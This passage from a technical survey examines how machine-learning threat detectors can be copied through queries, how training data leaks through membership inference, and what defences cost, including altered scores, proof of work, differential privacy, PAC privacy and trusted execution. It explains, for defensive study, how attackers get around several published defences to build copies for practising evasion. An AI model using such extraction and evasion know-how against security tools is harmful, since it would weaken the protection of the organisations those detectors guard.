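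The construction relies on a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). The secret is a set of positions in a string of n bits. Each example is a random string with a label for whether those positions contain an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. If every label were right, an attacker could find the secret from a little more than n examples by solving linear equations, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when some labels are wrong.

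Someone who can choose the strings has a much easier task, because a string with a single 1 tests one position directly. An onlooker would notice such strings immediately, so a covert learner hides its useful queries inside strings that seem random. If LPN is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish what the onlooker sees from a record fabricated using only random examples. Canetti and Karchmer built covert learners for noisy parities and decision trees.

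Karchmer turned this into an attack on defences. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A complete defence must accept a customer who sends ordinary random inputs.
2. A covert learner sends inputs that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from ordinary ones, as long as LPN is hard.
3. The defence is itself an efficient algorithm. If it rejected the covert learner noticeably more often than the honest customer, it would be telling them apart, which contradicts step 2.
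4. The defence therefore lets the covert learner through. The learner ends up with an accurate copy, so the defence is not sound.

The theorem covers models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, meaning a tree whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. It assumes that LPN is subexponentially hard, meaning the time to solve it grows at least as fast as 2^(n^c) for some constant c > 0. An "efficient" defence is one that runs in polynomial time, and a detector with a deadline of milliseconds could hardly use a slower one. The attacker can fix all the queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the defence works, so keeping the defence's statistical tests secret would not help.

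### What changes when attackers must send real traffic

The basic covert learner sends strings that look like uniformly random bits, which real traffic does not resemble. For example, a random set of flow features might have an average packet length above the maximum packet length. A defence could reject such a flow without solving LPN, because no honest customer would send it. Karchmer extends covert learning to inputs whose features are independent but not uniformly distributed, but this version works only for models that depend on very few features, with a limit that grows with the logarithm of the total number. The features of a flow are also far from independent, since the total number of bytes is the number of packets times their average length.

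The theorem therefore leaves open whether a complete and sound defence exists for a detector whose attackers must send real traffic. A designer of such a defence would have to prove that no set of valid flows can carry hidden queries, which is hard for protocols that let senders choose ports, packet sizes and delays.

A service that scans programs is closer to the theorem's setting. Many malware models use yes-or-no features, such as whether a program imports a certain function. A program's author can switch on many of these features by adding unused imports, though removing an import that the program needs would break it. The theorem still describes what happens as models grow, so it doesn't give a number of queries for a particular detector with 28 features.

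A more practical objection is that the proof the defence was supposed to make possible requires a model that nobody can learn efficiently from random examples, but the detector's makers trained theirs on examples. An attacker with access to ordinary traffic can have the detector label it and train a model in the same way. Perfect query monitoring would force attackers to use realistic inputs, which may slow them down but would not make the detector hard to learn.

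### What the defences that alter answers prove

Other defences return slightly false scores so that a model trained on them performs worse. Four recent works support this approach with theorems, but none proves that attempts to copy a detector will fail.

Tang and colleagues keep the label the same and make the scores coarser. For each label, their defence keeps a list of score vectors it has already returned. For a new query, it returns the first vector on the list that is within an allowed distance of the true scores. If there is none, it returns the true scores and adds them to the list. Because the list's order never changes, repeating a query always gives the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging repeated answers.

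Their theorem limits how well anyone can recover the true scores. For N queries and C labels, the expected squared error, summed over all scores, is at least

(NC / 2πe) × exp(2h / NC),

where h is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the true scores remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. Scores that add up to 1 contain one redundant number per answer, which has to be left out first. Otherwise h is minus infinity and the bound is zero. Suppose a detector's malicious scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the defence returns the same value for all of them. Then h is ln 0.5 for a single query, and no method can recover the score with a typical error below 0.12.

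This bound applies only to the scores, so an attacker can ignore them and train on the labels. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that no defence that preserves the labels works well when there are few classes, and a threat detector usually has just two. With two classes, any two score vectors for the same label are within the distance they allow in their main tests, so the defence would return one fixed vector per label, which is practically the same as hiding the scores.

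Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, track how much of each class's typical region a user's queries have covered. Above a threshold, the defence returns scores designed to push a copy's training in the wrong direction. To set the threshold, they calculate how many honest answers to allow for a chosen error ε of the copy and a failure probability δ:

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this permits 18,444 honest answers. The standard formula used here gives a number of samples that is enough to estimate an error rate, but it does not show that an attacker with fewer samples must fail. For example, 793 well-chosen answers are enough to copy the linear rule above with an error of 0.5%.

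*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original model with a group of three models trained to stay accurate while making a simulated copier do badly. One of the paper's theorems bounds the difference between this training goal as measured on a sample and its true value, assuming that the loss is bounded and that the attacker's queries come from the same distribution as the training data. Under these assumptions, a large enough sample gives a reliable measure of the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to copying, though the trade-off itself may still be poor.

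Their other theorem deals with attackers who have no real data and invent their queries. It bounds the gap between the copy's error on real inputs and its error on invented ones by

2ρL × W₁,

where ρ and L limit how sharply the loss and the models can change, and W₁ measures the distance between real and invented inputs. Cheng and colleagues take this as support for making that distance larger. But the formula is an upper limit on the gap, so a larger distance allows the copy to do worse on real inputs without forcing it to.

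The measured results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, show how much the attacker's use of labels matters:

| Defence | What the attacker uses | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, with defence | Original's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (Tang and colleagues) | Best attack tested | 87.86% | 86.16% | 93.70%, 93.70% |
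| *ModelGuard* | Best attack tested | 87.86% | 85.36% | 93.70%, 93.70% |
| *QUEEN* | Scores, taken at face value | 87.42% | 10.00% | 92.74%, 90.01% |
| *QUEEN* | Labels | 83.78% | 81.17% | 92.74%, 90.01% |
| *QUEEN* | Best attack tested | 87.42% | 84.24% | 92.74%, 90.01% |
| *MISLEADER* | Scores | 87.36% | 40.70% | 94.91%, 95.46% |
| *MISLEADER* | Labels | 84.67% | 71.04% | 94.91%, 95.46% |

*The three papers use different models and attacks, so rows from different papers are not directly comparable. The MISLEADER rows are for one type of copy and for attackers who invent their queries.*

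With QUEEN, the attacker's copy is 10% accurate, which is no better than guessing, but discarding the scores and using only the labels brings it back to 81%. QUEEN also lowers the original model's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, which in a threat detector would mean more missed attacks and false alarms. MISLEADER limits copying best when the attacker uses labels, although a copy that is right 71% of the time may still be good enough for practising how to evade the detector.

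A defence can hide more information when the model has more classes. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Tang and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the best copy from 71% to 56%, and hiding the scores reduced it to 53%.

Wang, Yang and Ding measure a defence by comparing the cost of copying the model through queries with the cost of collecting equally useful data elsewhere. The cost of copying is the number of queries an attacker needs for a copy with error ε, multiplied by the price of a query. If labelling a flow by hand costs a dollar and a query costs a tenth of a cent, an attacker who needs either 10,000 hand-labelled flows or 793 queries would pay 10,000 dollars for the flows or 79 cents for the queries. The formal definition takes the limit as ε approaches zero, so it describes increasingly precise copies rather than one just accurate enough for evasion.

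They also derive defences with guarantees against attackers who use particular learning methods, such as polynomial regression, kernel regression or neural networks, and study the worst case when the attacker's method is unknown. Most of the analysis assumes that the attacker sends all queries at once and that the answers are numbers to which the defence can add an error. A detector that returns only a verdict would have to give wrong verdicts instead.

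Returning wrong verdicts at random gives too little protection to justify the errors. If the detector flips 5% of its verdicts at random, each answer still carries 0.71 bits, so the minimum number of queries rises by only 40%. Wang, Yang and Ding likewise conclude that a defence should adapt its errors to the queries and the expected attack. Random flipping would also give honest customers wrong verdicts 5% of the time, which is unacceptable in a security product.

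### What altered answers cost in time

Returning only labels takes no extra time, but it removes information that honest customers may use, for instance to decide which alerts to investigate first. Returning a few broad levels, such as low, medium and high, would be a compromise.

The coarser scores that Tang and colleagues propose add little delay, since the defence only compares each answer with a list. They also tested a version that solves an optimization problem for every answer, and it slowed responses considerably. In tests by Chen and colleagues, QUEEN took 2.5 to 4.6 seconds for 1,000 queries, which averages 2.5 to 4.6 milliseconds each. One query would therefore use at least half of the example detector's deadline, and 10,000 queries a second would keep 25 to 46 machines like theirs busy. MISLEADER runs three models. If each takes 20 microseconds, a verdict takes 60 and the load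 on one core rises from 20% to 60%. One core could still handle that, but voting on 220 noisy copies with all three models would take 132 cores instead of 44.

### Rate limits and proof of work

A rate limit caps the number of answers each customer can get. It suits a file-scanning service, where an honest customer might submit a few hundred files a day. With a limit of 100 a day, an attacker needs eight days to collect 793 answers from one account, or less than a day from ten. But a network detector's customer needs a verdict on every flow. The example detector gives 793 verdicts in 0.08 seconds of normal work, so no useful limit is possible for someone who runs it on their own network.

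*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to slow down copying without making the answers less accurate. Before the server releases an answer, the customer's computer must find an ending for a given text so that the hash of the whole text, a kind of digital fingerprint, starts with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, but the server can check the solution with one.

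The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the customer's queries seem to reveal. To estimate this, the server keeps a set of "teacher" models trained on separate parts of the data and has them vote on each query. If the teachers agree, the answer reveals little about any training record and the puzzle stays easy.

The puzzles add little delay for ordinary users. For 10,000 queries about handwritten digits, they raised an ordinary user's total time from 74 to 84 seconds, while an attacker who sent unrelated photographs went from 74 seconds to almost six hours. But they delayed an attacker with realistic images by only 3% to 24%, depending on the dataset, and this attacker made the best copies. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 queries and 163 seconds were enough for this attacker to make a copy with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the original. The measure tracks how much answers reveal about training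 records, and answers that reveal little about any record can still help an attacker copy the model.

Deadlines are another obstacle. Dziedzic and colleagues used 50 teachers for CIFAR-10 and 250 for the digits. If each teacher took as long to run as the example detector's model, running 250 would take 5 milliseconds, the entire deadline. The time to solve a puzzle also varies because each attempt succeeds by chance, and one puzzle in 100 takes more than 4.6 times the average. On a firewall, nobody could solve the puzzles, since the computers that send traffic through it have not asked for a verdict. Proof of work is therefore an option only for services that customers query deliberately.

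### Query monitoring and its false alarms

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) monitors queries to a malware detector, mainly to catch attackers who change a malicious program step by step until the detector calls it benign. Earlier monitors, developed mostly for images, checked whether queries were unusually similar to each other or far from the training data. These checks worked poorly for malware because attackers add features from harmless programs instead of making many tiny changes.

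MalProtect computes several indicators, such as how many features recent queries share and how unusual each query is, and another model uses them to decide whether an attack is under way. In tests on Android and Windows malware, it reduced the success rate of repeated-query evasion attacks by more than 80%. Even an attacker who knew exactly how it worked did not achieve significant evasion. No proof backs these results. For attackers who first train a copy of the model, Rashid and Such report only some protection and expect ordinary rate limits to help.

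MalProtect pools the queries of all customers, so an attacker cannot hide by opening more accounts. But an honest customer's query might set off the alarm if it arrives during an attack.

Because copiers are rare, most of the customers a monitor flags can be honest, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is copying the model, and a monitor flags 90% of copiers and 1% of honest customers. For every 1,000 customers, it will flag about ten honest ones and, on average, 0.9 copiers, so only about 8% of flagged customers are copiers. Cutting off all of them would be unreasonable. Hiding the model's scores from them or reviewing their accounts by hand would do less damage.

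A monitor meant to stop copying can read a record of the queries after the verdicts are sent, whereas a defence that alters answers must finish before each verdict is due. The only harm from the monitor's delay is that the attacker keeps the answers released in the meantime. If a customer sends 20 queries a second and the monitor runs ten seconds behind, the customer gets at most 200 extra bits, less than half of what the linear rule requires. A monitor against evasion can tolerate less delay, because a single successful input can be enough.

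### Proving ownership after a theft

*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a suspect model is a copy. The owner adds Gaussian noise to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally before it chooses a label. To test a suspect, the owner runs both models on the same verification inputs and estimates the mutual information between their embeddings, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If the estimate is above a threshold, the owner claims that the suspect is a copy.

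The noise sets an upper limit on the mutual information,

β = nΔ² / (2σ²),

where n is the number of inputs, Δ is the largest difference between the embeddings of neighbouring inputs and σ is the strength of the noise. The threshold lies between zero and β and rises with the number of queries that the owner thinks the thief made. Shen and colleagues prove that false accusations and missed copies both become exponentially rarer as the number of verification inputs, V, grows. If a copy's true mutual information I is above the threshold τ, the chance of missing it is at most

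exp(−2V(I − τ)² / C²),

where C reflects how much a single input can change the estimate. With V = 1,000 and a margin I − τ of 5% of C, this is 0.7%.

The guarantee depends on that margin. The limit β applies to both copies and independently built models, so it does not separate them by itself. The formulas do not ensure that a copy scores above the threshold or that an independent model scores below it, so this has to be tested experimentally. Two detectors trained on the same public traffic could resemble each other without any theft. Adding noise to the embeddings also changes the model, so the operator has to recompute any evasion certificates.

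The test requires access to the suspect model's embeddings, which a rival selling a copied detector would probably not hand over without a court order. The test also doesn't prevent copying. Someone who copies a detector to practice evading it can keep the copy on a private machine, where the owner can't test it.

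## Limiting what the answers reveal about the training data

The answers that let an attacker copy a detector can also give away facts about its training records. Security teams train detectors on material that they would never publish:

- Customers' traffic shows who connected to whom and when, even without the contents of messages. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, point out that such data may count as personal data under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR.
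- Incident records tie a company to a break-in that it may never have disclosed.
- Malware samples and attack recordings show which attacks the defender has already seen. An attacker who learns that a tool is not among them knows that it is still worth using.

Trained models can retain specific details of their training data. *PrivFly* (Menssouri and Amhoud, 2026) examined a detector for drone networks and found that it gave great weight to one device's hardware address and used one particular IP address to recognize the rarest attack.

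*Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) applies membership inference to models that search program code for security flaws. The attacker feeds the model's raw scores, its confidence and its error on the correct label to a second model, which guesses whether a given piece of code was in the training data.

### What differential privacy promises

The limit that differential privacy (DP) sets on one record's influence has an exact form. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every set S of possible results,

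Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often 0.00001.

A limit on membership inference follows in a few lines. Suppose a record has a 50% chance of being in the training set. Let α be the attacker's error rate on absent records and β the error rate on present ones. Applying the definition in both directions gives

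1 − β ≤ e^ε α + δ and 1 − α ≤ e^ε β + δ.

Adding the two shows that α + β is at least 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). The attacker guesses correctly with probability 1 − (α + β)/2, which is therefore at most

1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

If a model is trained with ε-differential privacy, an attacker who starts with even odds can correctly guess whether a particular record was in the training data with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73.1% at ε = 1 and 95.3% at ε = 3. At ε = 10 it exceeds 99.99%, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

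For other starting probabilities, an attacker under DP can multiply the odds that a record is in the training set by at most e^ε, ignoring δ. If one candidate record in ten is in the training set, then with ε = 1 the attacker can be at most 23% sure that any given candidate is.

### What private training costs a detector

The usual way to train a neural network with DP is called DP-SGD. It changes how the network learns from each batch of records:

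1. For each record separately, calculate the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error on it.
2. Shrink any change larger than a fixed limit C down to size C.
3. Add up the changes, add Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and apply the average.

An accounting formula then converts the amount of noise and the number of steps into ε and δ.

All the noise is added during training, so the example detector could still return a verdict in 20 microseconds. As *DataGuard* (2026) explains, anything computed from the output of a DP method keeps the method's guarantee, so the detector could release any number of verdicts, or even its weights, without weakening that guarantee. Training is slower, however. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a slowdown of 10 to 30 times per pass through the data.

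The larger drawback is lower accuracy, especially on rare attacks. Tory and colleagues simulated ten organizations training a shared detector on UNSW-NB15 traffic. At ε = 1, the F1 score fell from 0.954 to 0.738. The detector caught 52.5% of attacks that inject shellcode (small pieces of attack code) and only one of five worms. Five worms are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but detection of both attack types recovered at ε = 3. With a learning rate suited to ordinary training, the F1 score at ε = 1 was only 0.007, so a poor published result may reflect bad settings as well as the effect of privacy protection.

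Overall accuracy can completely hide the loss. With DP at ε = 11.17, Menssouri and Amhoud's detector was 97% accurate but missed all four examples of the rarest attack, and that ε is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee in return. *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification* (2026) reports the same pattern in home networks, where classification worsened most for the small traffic categories while web traffic remained easy to recognize.

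These losses follow from the definition. Suppose a detector trained without any example of a new attack has a 1% chance of flagging it. At ε = 1, adding one example can raise this chance to at most 2.7%, and adding four to at most 55%. The detector needs at least five examples to reach 90%. Ordinary training has no such limit, so one good example may be enough.

Menssouri and Amhoud improved detection of the rare attack by using SMOTE, which blends pairs of similar records, to expand ten examples to 500. Together with a pretraining step, this raised the F1 score from 73% to 99%. But SMOTE undermines the privacy guarantee, because each real record contributes to about 98 of the 490 artificial ones, and DP-SGD limits the influence of each artificial record separately. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that using SMOTE before DP training increases the effective ε exponentially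 with the number of features, so the reported ε is too low unless the operator corrects for this.

### Retraining on a stream

A detector that retrains on fresh traffic releases a series of models, and a record that stays in the training set influences all of them. The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up the models' ε and δ values. Thirty daily models with ε = 1 then have a total ε of 30, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

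This sum is a safe but pessimistic limit. With plain Gaussian noise, the exact limit depends on the square root of the number of models. If each model has ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who sees all of them can guess membership correctly at most about 77% of the time after 30 days. After a year, the limit is above 99%.

An operator can avoid the build-up by using each record in only one update. Later models then learn nothing more from that record, so its total ε stays at 1. But each update has fewer records to learn from, so the noise is proportionally larger.

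Successive versions also help an attacker more directly. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) studies attackers who can compare a model before and after an update. If a detector becomes much more confident about a certain flow after Tuesday's update, the record of that flow probably arrived shortly before. For an incident record, that would reveal roughly when the break-in happened.

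The privacy guarantee for a stream also depends on what counts as one record. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) describes event-level privacy, which compares streams that differ in a single update. For a detector, that update could be one network flow among the thousands in a break-in. *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (2026) aims to hide whether a user took part, and notes that the simplest analyses of continual release do not directly apply. Deleting one entry moves every later entry up one place, which can change all the later training batches.

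### Adding noise only where models disagree

Private prediction adds noise to a model's answers and leaves the model itself unchanged. This suits a detector whose customers never see the weights. With differential privacy (DP), however, the noise has to cover the worst case. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) found that the standard DP method's accuracy falls to that of random guessing as the number of answers grows.

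Their alternative relies on PAC privacy ("probably approximately correct"), which fits the noise to how much the answer actually depends on the training data. The system works as follows:

1. Draw 128 random halves of the available records so that each record is in exactly 64 of them. Train one model on each half, and secretly choose one of the 128 as the real model.
2. Run all 128 models on each query and measure how much their answers vary.
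3. Add Gaussian noise in proportion to this variation to the real model's answer, and release the resulting label.

An attacker may know all the records, all the possible halves and the training method, but not which half the model was trained on. Any given record has a 50% chance of being in that half.

Each answer has a budget b, which caps the mutual information between the answer and the choice of half. For a verdict coded as 1 (malicious) or 0 (benign), the variance of the noise is

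q(1 − q)/(2b),

where q is the share of models that answer "malicious". If the models are unanimous, q(1 − q) is zero and the verdict needs no noise, since it would have been the same whichever half was real.

Attackers can choose later queries in response to earlier answers, so Zhu and colleagues' system tracks what an ideal attacker would believe by now about which half is real and weights the 128 answers accordingly. This correction limits the total leakage after T answers to at most T × b. Earlier methods for the same situation either let the total grow with the square of T or needed DP-like noise. The proof assumes that the attacker has no side channel.

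On CIFAR-10, the system was right 87.79% of the time with b = 2⁻³², or about one four-billionth. A single model trained on all the data reached 97.37%. Using half the data lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and the noise lowered it by another eight. The best differentially private training from scratch that Zhu and colleagues cite reached 72.32% at ε = 1.

Accuracy hardly changed between b = 2⁻¹⁶ and b = 2⁻³². If one model in 128 disagrees with the others and b = 2⁻³², the variance formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4,080. The two possible answers are only 1 apart, so the verdict is effectively random. It is already very nearly random at b = 2⁻¹⁶, so reducing the budget further can lower accuracy only slightly.

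In a threat detector, those coin flips are a weakness. An evader only has to find a flow on which one model in 128 is wrong, and about half the attempts will get through. Results on ordinary data do not show this. On a table of bank customers, about 89% of whom turned down the bank's offer, accuracy fell only from 91.98% to 90.29%, but always answering "no" would have done almost as well.

The system must also hide its confidence scores, because they vary between models even when the labels agree. When Zhu and colleagues released noisy scores instead of labels at b = 2⁻³², accuracy on the bank data fell to 50.19%.

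### How long the answer budget lasts

The attacker's success rate p after T answers satisfies

p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ T × b.

Zhu and colleagues calculate a limit of 51.08% after a million answers, but the example detector gives that many in 100 seconds.

| Answers seen | Time at 10,000 a second | Total leakage allowed, T × b | Limit on membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 seconds | 0.0002 | 51.1% |
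| 100 million | 2.8 hours | 0.023 | 60.7% |
| 477 million | 13 hours | 0.111 | 73.1%, as with DP at ε = 1 |
| 864 million | 1 day | 0.201 | 81% |
| 2.98 billion | 3.4 days | 0.693 | 100% |

*Calculated for an attacker who sees every answer, with b = 2⁻³².*

Few attackers see every answer. A customer who receives 1% of the answers collects 8.64 million a day, and the limit for one day's answers is 53.2%. The limit still reaches 100% after about 11 months, or sooner if customers pool their answers.

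The operator can extend the budget from 3.4 days to almost two and a half years by lowering b to 2⁻⁴⁰. This should not noticeably reduce accuracy, because disputed verdicts are coin flips anyway.

Counting only disputed verdicts toward the leakage total would also help, since unanimous ones reveal nothing about which half was chosen. If 5% of verdicts were disputed, a day's answers would raise the limit to 57% instead of 81%. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) found a similar margin when they applied the method to text generation, where measured leakage was only about 17% of the amount counted.

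Computing power is a more immediate constraint. Running 128 models takes 2.56 milliseconds on one core (128 × 20 µs). That fits within the 5-millisecond deadline, but 10,000 verdicts a second would keep 25.6 cores busy, compared with a fifth of one core for a single model. With 32 cores running four models each, a verdict takes 0.08 milliseconds plus an average wait of 0.16 milliseconds. The models can run in parallel, but the system has to add noise to disputed verdicts in order, because each one changes the weights for the next. Retraining also takes about 64 times as much work as for a single model, because each of the 128 models trains on half the data.

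Combining this method with randomized smoothing would take far more computation. If each of the 128 models classified 220 noisy copies of an input, a verdict would take 0.56 seconds on one core, and the detector would need more than 5,600 cores.

Using fewer models would take less computing power. Sixteen would need only 3.2 cores, and any even number gives the attacker the same 50% chance of guessing correctly about a single record. Zhu and colleagues chose 128 so that an attacker who knows all the halves has less than a 1% chance of guessing which one is real.

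*SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated runs for database queries by calculating the answers for 64 random halves of the data in a single query, which takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. This works because one pass through the data can update 64 counts or sums side by side. The same method does not work for models that are trained separately.

### A private detector is still easy to copy

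Zhu and colleagues also used their private system to label 210,000 public images for training a new model. They used a statistical test to discard labels that the noise might have changed, which left about 84,000, of which more than 95% were correct. The new model trained on these was 91.86% accurate on CIFAR-10, better than the private system itself.

The new model can answer any number of queries, because nothing computed from the private labels can reveal more than the labels did, so the limit on membership inference stays at 50.49%. Zhu and colleagues present this as a way to publish a useful model, but a customer could make a copy in much the same way. The example detector answers 210,000 queries in 21 seconds. The test requires knowing how much noise each label carries. The customer would not normally know this, but could send a flow several times to see whether its verdict changes.

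The paper lists a bound on model extraction of less than 1% after a million queries. The bound applies to an attacker trying to identify exactly which of the 128 models is the real one. It doesn't count a copy that performs as well as the original as a success, although such a copy would help an attacker evade the detector.

### Is membership inference a real threat?

If membership inference rarely works in practice, an operator may be giving up accuracy for nothing. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that it seldom threatens anyone. They reviewed 13 influential attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. An effective attack, in their view, must meet four conditions:

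- The model performs nearly as well on new data as on its training data, with a gap of at most ten percentage points.
- Its accuracy is within 5% of the best available.
- At least 95% of the records that the attacker calls members really are members, when 10% of candidates are.
- The attack does not require a disproportionate amount of computing.

No attack met all four conditions. The third is hard to meet because members of the training set are usually rare among the candidates. One attack correctly flagged 7.3% of members and wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, 98.7% of the candidates it flags are members. This falls to 89% if one candidate in ten is a member, and to 42% if one in a hundred is.

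Jebreel and colleagues add what they call the membership paradox. If the training data covers only part of a population, someone outside it may share the details the attacker knows about the target, so the attacker cannot be certain of learning anything about the target, whereas if the data covers everyone, membership is already known. They conclude that the accuracy lost to DP is out of proportion to the risk.

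This is persuasive for ordinary office traffic. Hardly anyone would gain from knowing that a particular web connection was in the training set, so hiding it is not worth losing 0.2 in F1. Incident records and malware samples are different because their membership in the training set is itself the secret, and Jebreel and colleagues also recognize that revealing it in such cases may violate privacy. A malware author can test the exact file, so similar records provide no deniability. Nor does the malware author need 95% certainty, because even a 70% chance that the defender has seen one of two tools is a good reason to use the other.

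Computation is also less of an obstacle for attacks on detectors. Jebreel and colleagues rate an attack as computationally demanding if it requires training two or more extra models, but a model that runs in 20 microseconds usually takes little computation to train. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, report that their attack outperforms earlier ones with less than 5% of the computation.

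Rare records are the easiest to identify as training data. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) found in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that some records remain exposed even in models that generalize well. These were often outliers, far from the typical examples of their class. The record of an unusual break-in is likely to be one of them.

*The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that the best membership inference attack sometimes needs many more reference samples than the model had training records. The attacks used in practice cannot benefit from so many, so an attacker with plenty of ordinary traffic might do better than published tests suggest.

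Simpler defences that have no formal proof can remove much of the risk that tests detect. On a dataset of shopping records, the attack tested by Khalil and colleagues was right 56.9% of the time. An ordinary penalty on large weights reduced this to 52.4% and raised the model's accuracy from 87.5% to 88.4%. DP at ε = 2.38 reduced the attack's success rate to 50.4%, but the model's accuracy fell to 61.2%.

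Differential privacy noise can also hinder attacks even when its formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. In a genomics exercise set up by NIST, *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) found that training with ε = 200 made an attack about 28% less accurate, while ε = 10 prevented the model from learning its task.

For most detectors, it is sensible to return only labels, penalize large weights and remove device addresses from the features. An operator with a few highly sensitive incidents can leave those records out of training, which protects them completely. Differential privacy would have kept the detector from learning much from them anyway.

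### Companies, pools and general properties

The guarantees described so far protect single records, but an attacker may want to learn about a whole company. With DP, the ε for a group is the ε for one record multiplied by the number of records in the group. If a company contributed 1,000 flows to a detector trained with ε = 1, the ε for that company is 1,000.

PAC privacy has a similar gap. When the system assigns flows to the halves one by one, every half contains about 500 of the company's 1,000 flows, so all 128 models are trained on the company's data. The noise hides which of the company's flows the real model used, but not that the company was a client. Zhu and colleagues prove a tighter limit for groups than for single records, but it applies to guessing exactly which members of the group are in the real half.

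Battiston and colleagues deal with this in databases by defining a privacy unit, such as a customer, and keeping all of that customer's rows together. A detector's training data could be split the same way, with each company entirely inside or outside each half. Half the models would then be trained without any of a given company's incidents, so they would disagree more often and more verdicts would be random.

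PAC privacy also assumes the attacker knows the whole pool of records, whereas DP compares training sets with and without a record. Suppose the 64 models trained on one incident record flag a certain flow and the other 64 pass it, so verdicts on that flow vary at random. If the record were not in the pool, all 128 models would pass the flow. Someone who sends the flow ten times and receives both verdicts therefore learns that the pool probably contains such an incident, but the theorem does not count this as leakage.

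General properties of the training data, such as the share of incidents that involve ransomware, are even harder to protect. Raising that share from 10% to 20% in a set of 100,000 records means changing 10,000 records, far too many for DP to hide. In the PAC system, every half of the pool has almost the same share as the whole, so unanimous answers can reveal the share without using any of the budget.

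Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani saw a related effect in generated text. They planted a string in the training data and made models memorize it. At a budget where membership inference did no better than chance, the system produced the string at nearly the same rate whether or not the real model had memorized it.

Neither method can completely hide which attacks a defender has seen. Anyone who sends a new attack can learn whether the defender can recognize it by checking whether the detector reliably blocks it.

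## Running the detector inside a trusted execution environment

Certificates, altered answers and private training all limit what an attacker can achieve by sending inputs and reading verdicts. An administrator of the machine that runs the detector has easier attacks available, such as copying the model from memory or replacing the program, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent. A TEE slows a small model on an ordinary processor only slightly, but moving data in and out takes longer, especially when a graphics processor (GPU) does the computing.

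### How a TEE works, step by step

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor runs several of them on one physical machine and can normally read all their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) turn a virtual machine into a confidential one, which the hypervisor cannot read. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, describe how this works together with an Nvidia H100 GPU:

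1. The processor isolates the virtual machine's private memory. A small program signed by Intel, the TDX module, manages this memory and handles all contact with the hypervisor.
2. The memory controller encrypts private data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Someone who taps the chips sees only encrypted data.
3. At launch, the hardware records a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it. The model's owner can check this fingerprint before releasing the key to the model.
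4. To use the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts the data and copies it to a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

The H100 does not encrypt its own memory. Its protection relies on access controls and on the difficulty of tapping memory stacks in the same package as the processor.

The signed fingerprint also matters for robustness certificates, since each certificate applies to a particular model. If the program loads the model's weights after launch, it has to check them itself, because the launch fingerprint doesn't cover them.

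### Which attackers it stops

When a security firm installs its detector on a customer's server, the customer's administrators can copy the weights unless the detector runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Inside a TEE, they can only send inputs and read verdicts, according to *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025). The customer can still copy a simple detector from its answers to a few hundred well-chosen inputs, and evasion works as before. Abdollahi and colleagues also tested membership inference with and without access to the weights. Hiding the weights lowered the attack's success rate by only 8.3% on average.

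A TEE can, however, enforce a query budget on a machine that the detector's owner doesn't control. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest building a maximum number of answers or an expiry date into the protected program. The count must survive restarts, or the operator could reset it by restarting the program.

If a company instead sends its traffic to a detector in someone else's cloud, the TEE should hide the traffic from the cloud's operator. This works only if the company's own sensor encrypts the flow records before sending them. Unencrypted packets pass through the operator's network card and shared memory before they reach the TEE, so the operator can read them.

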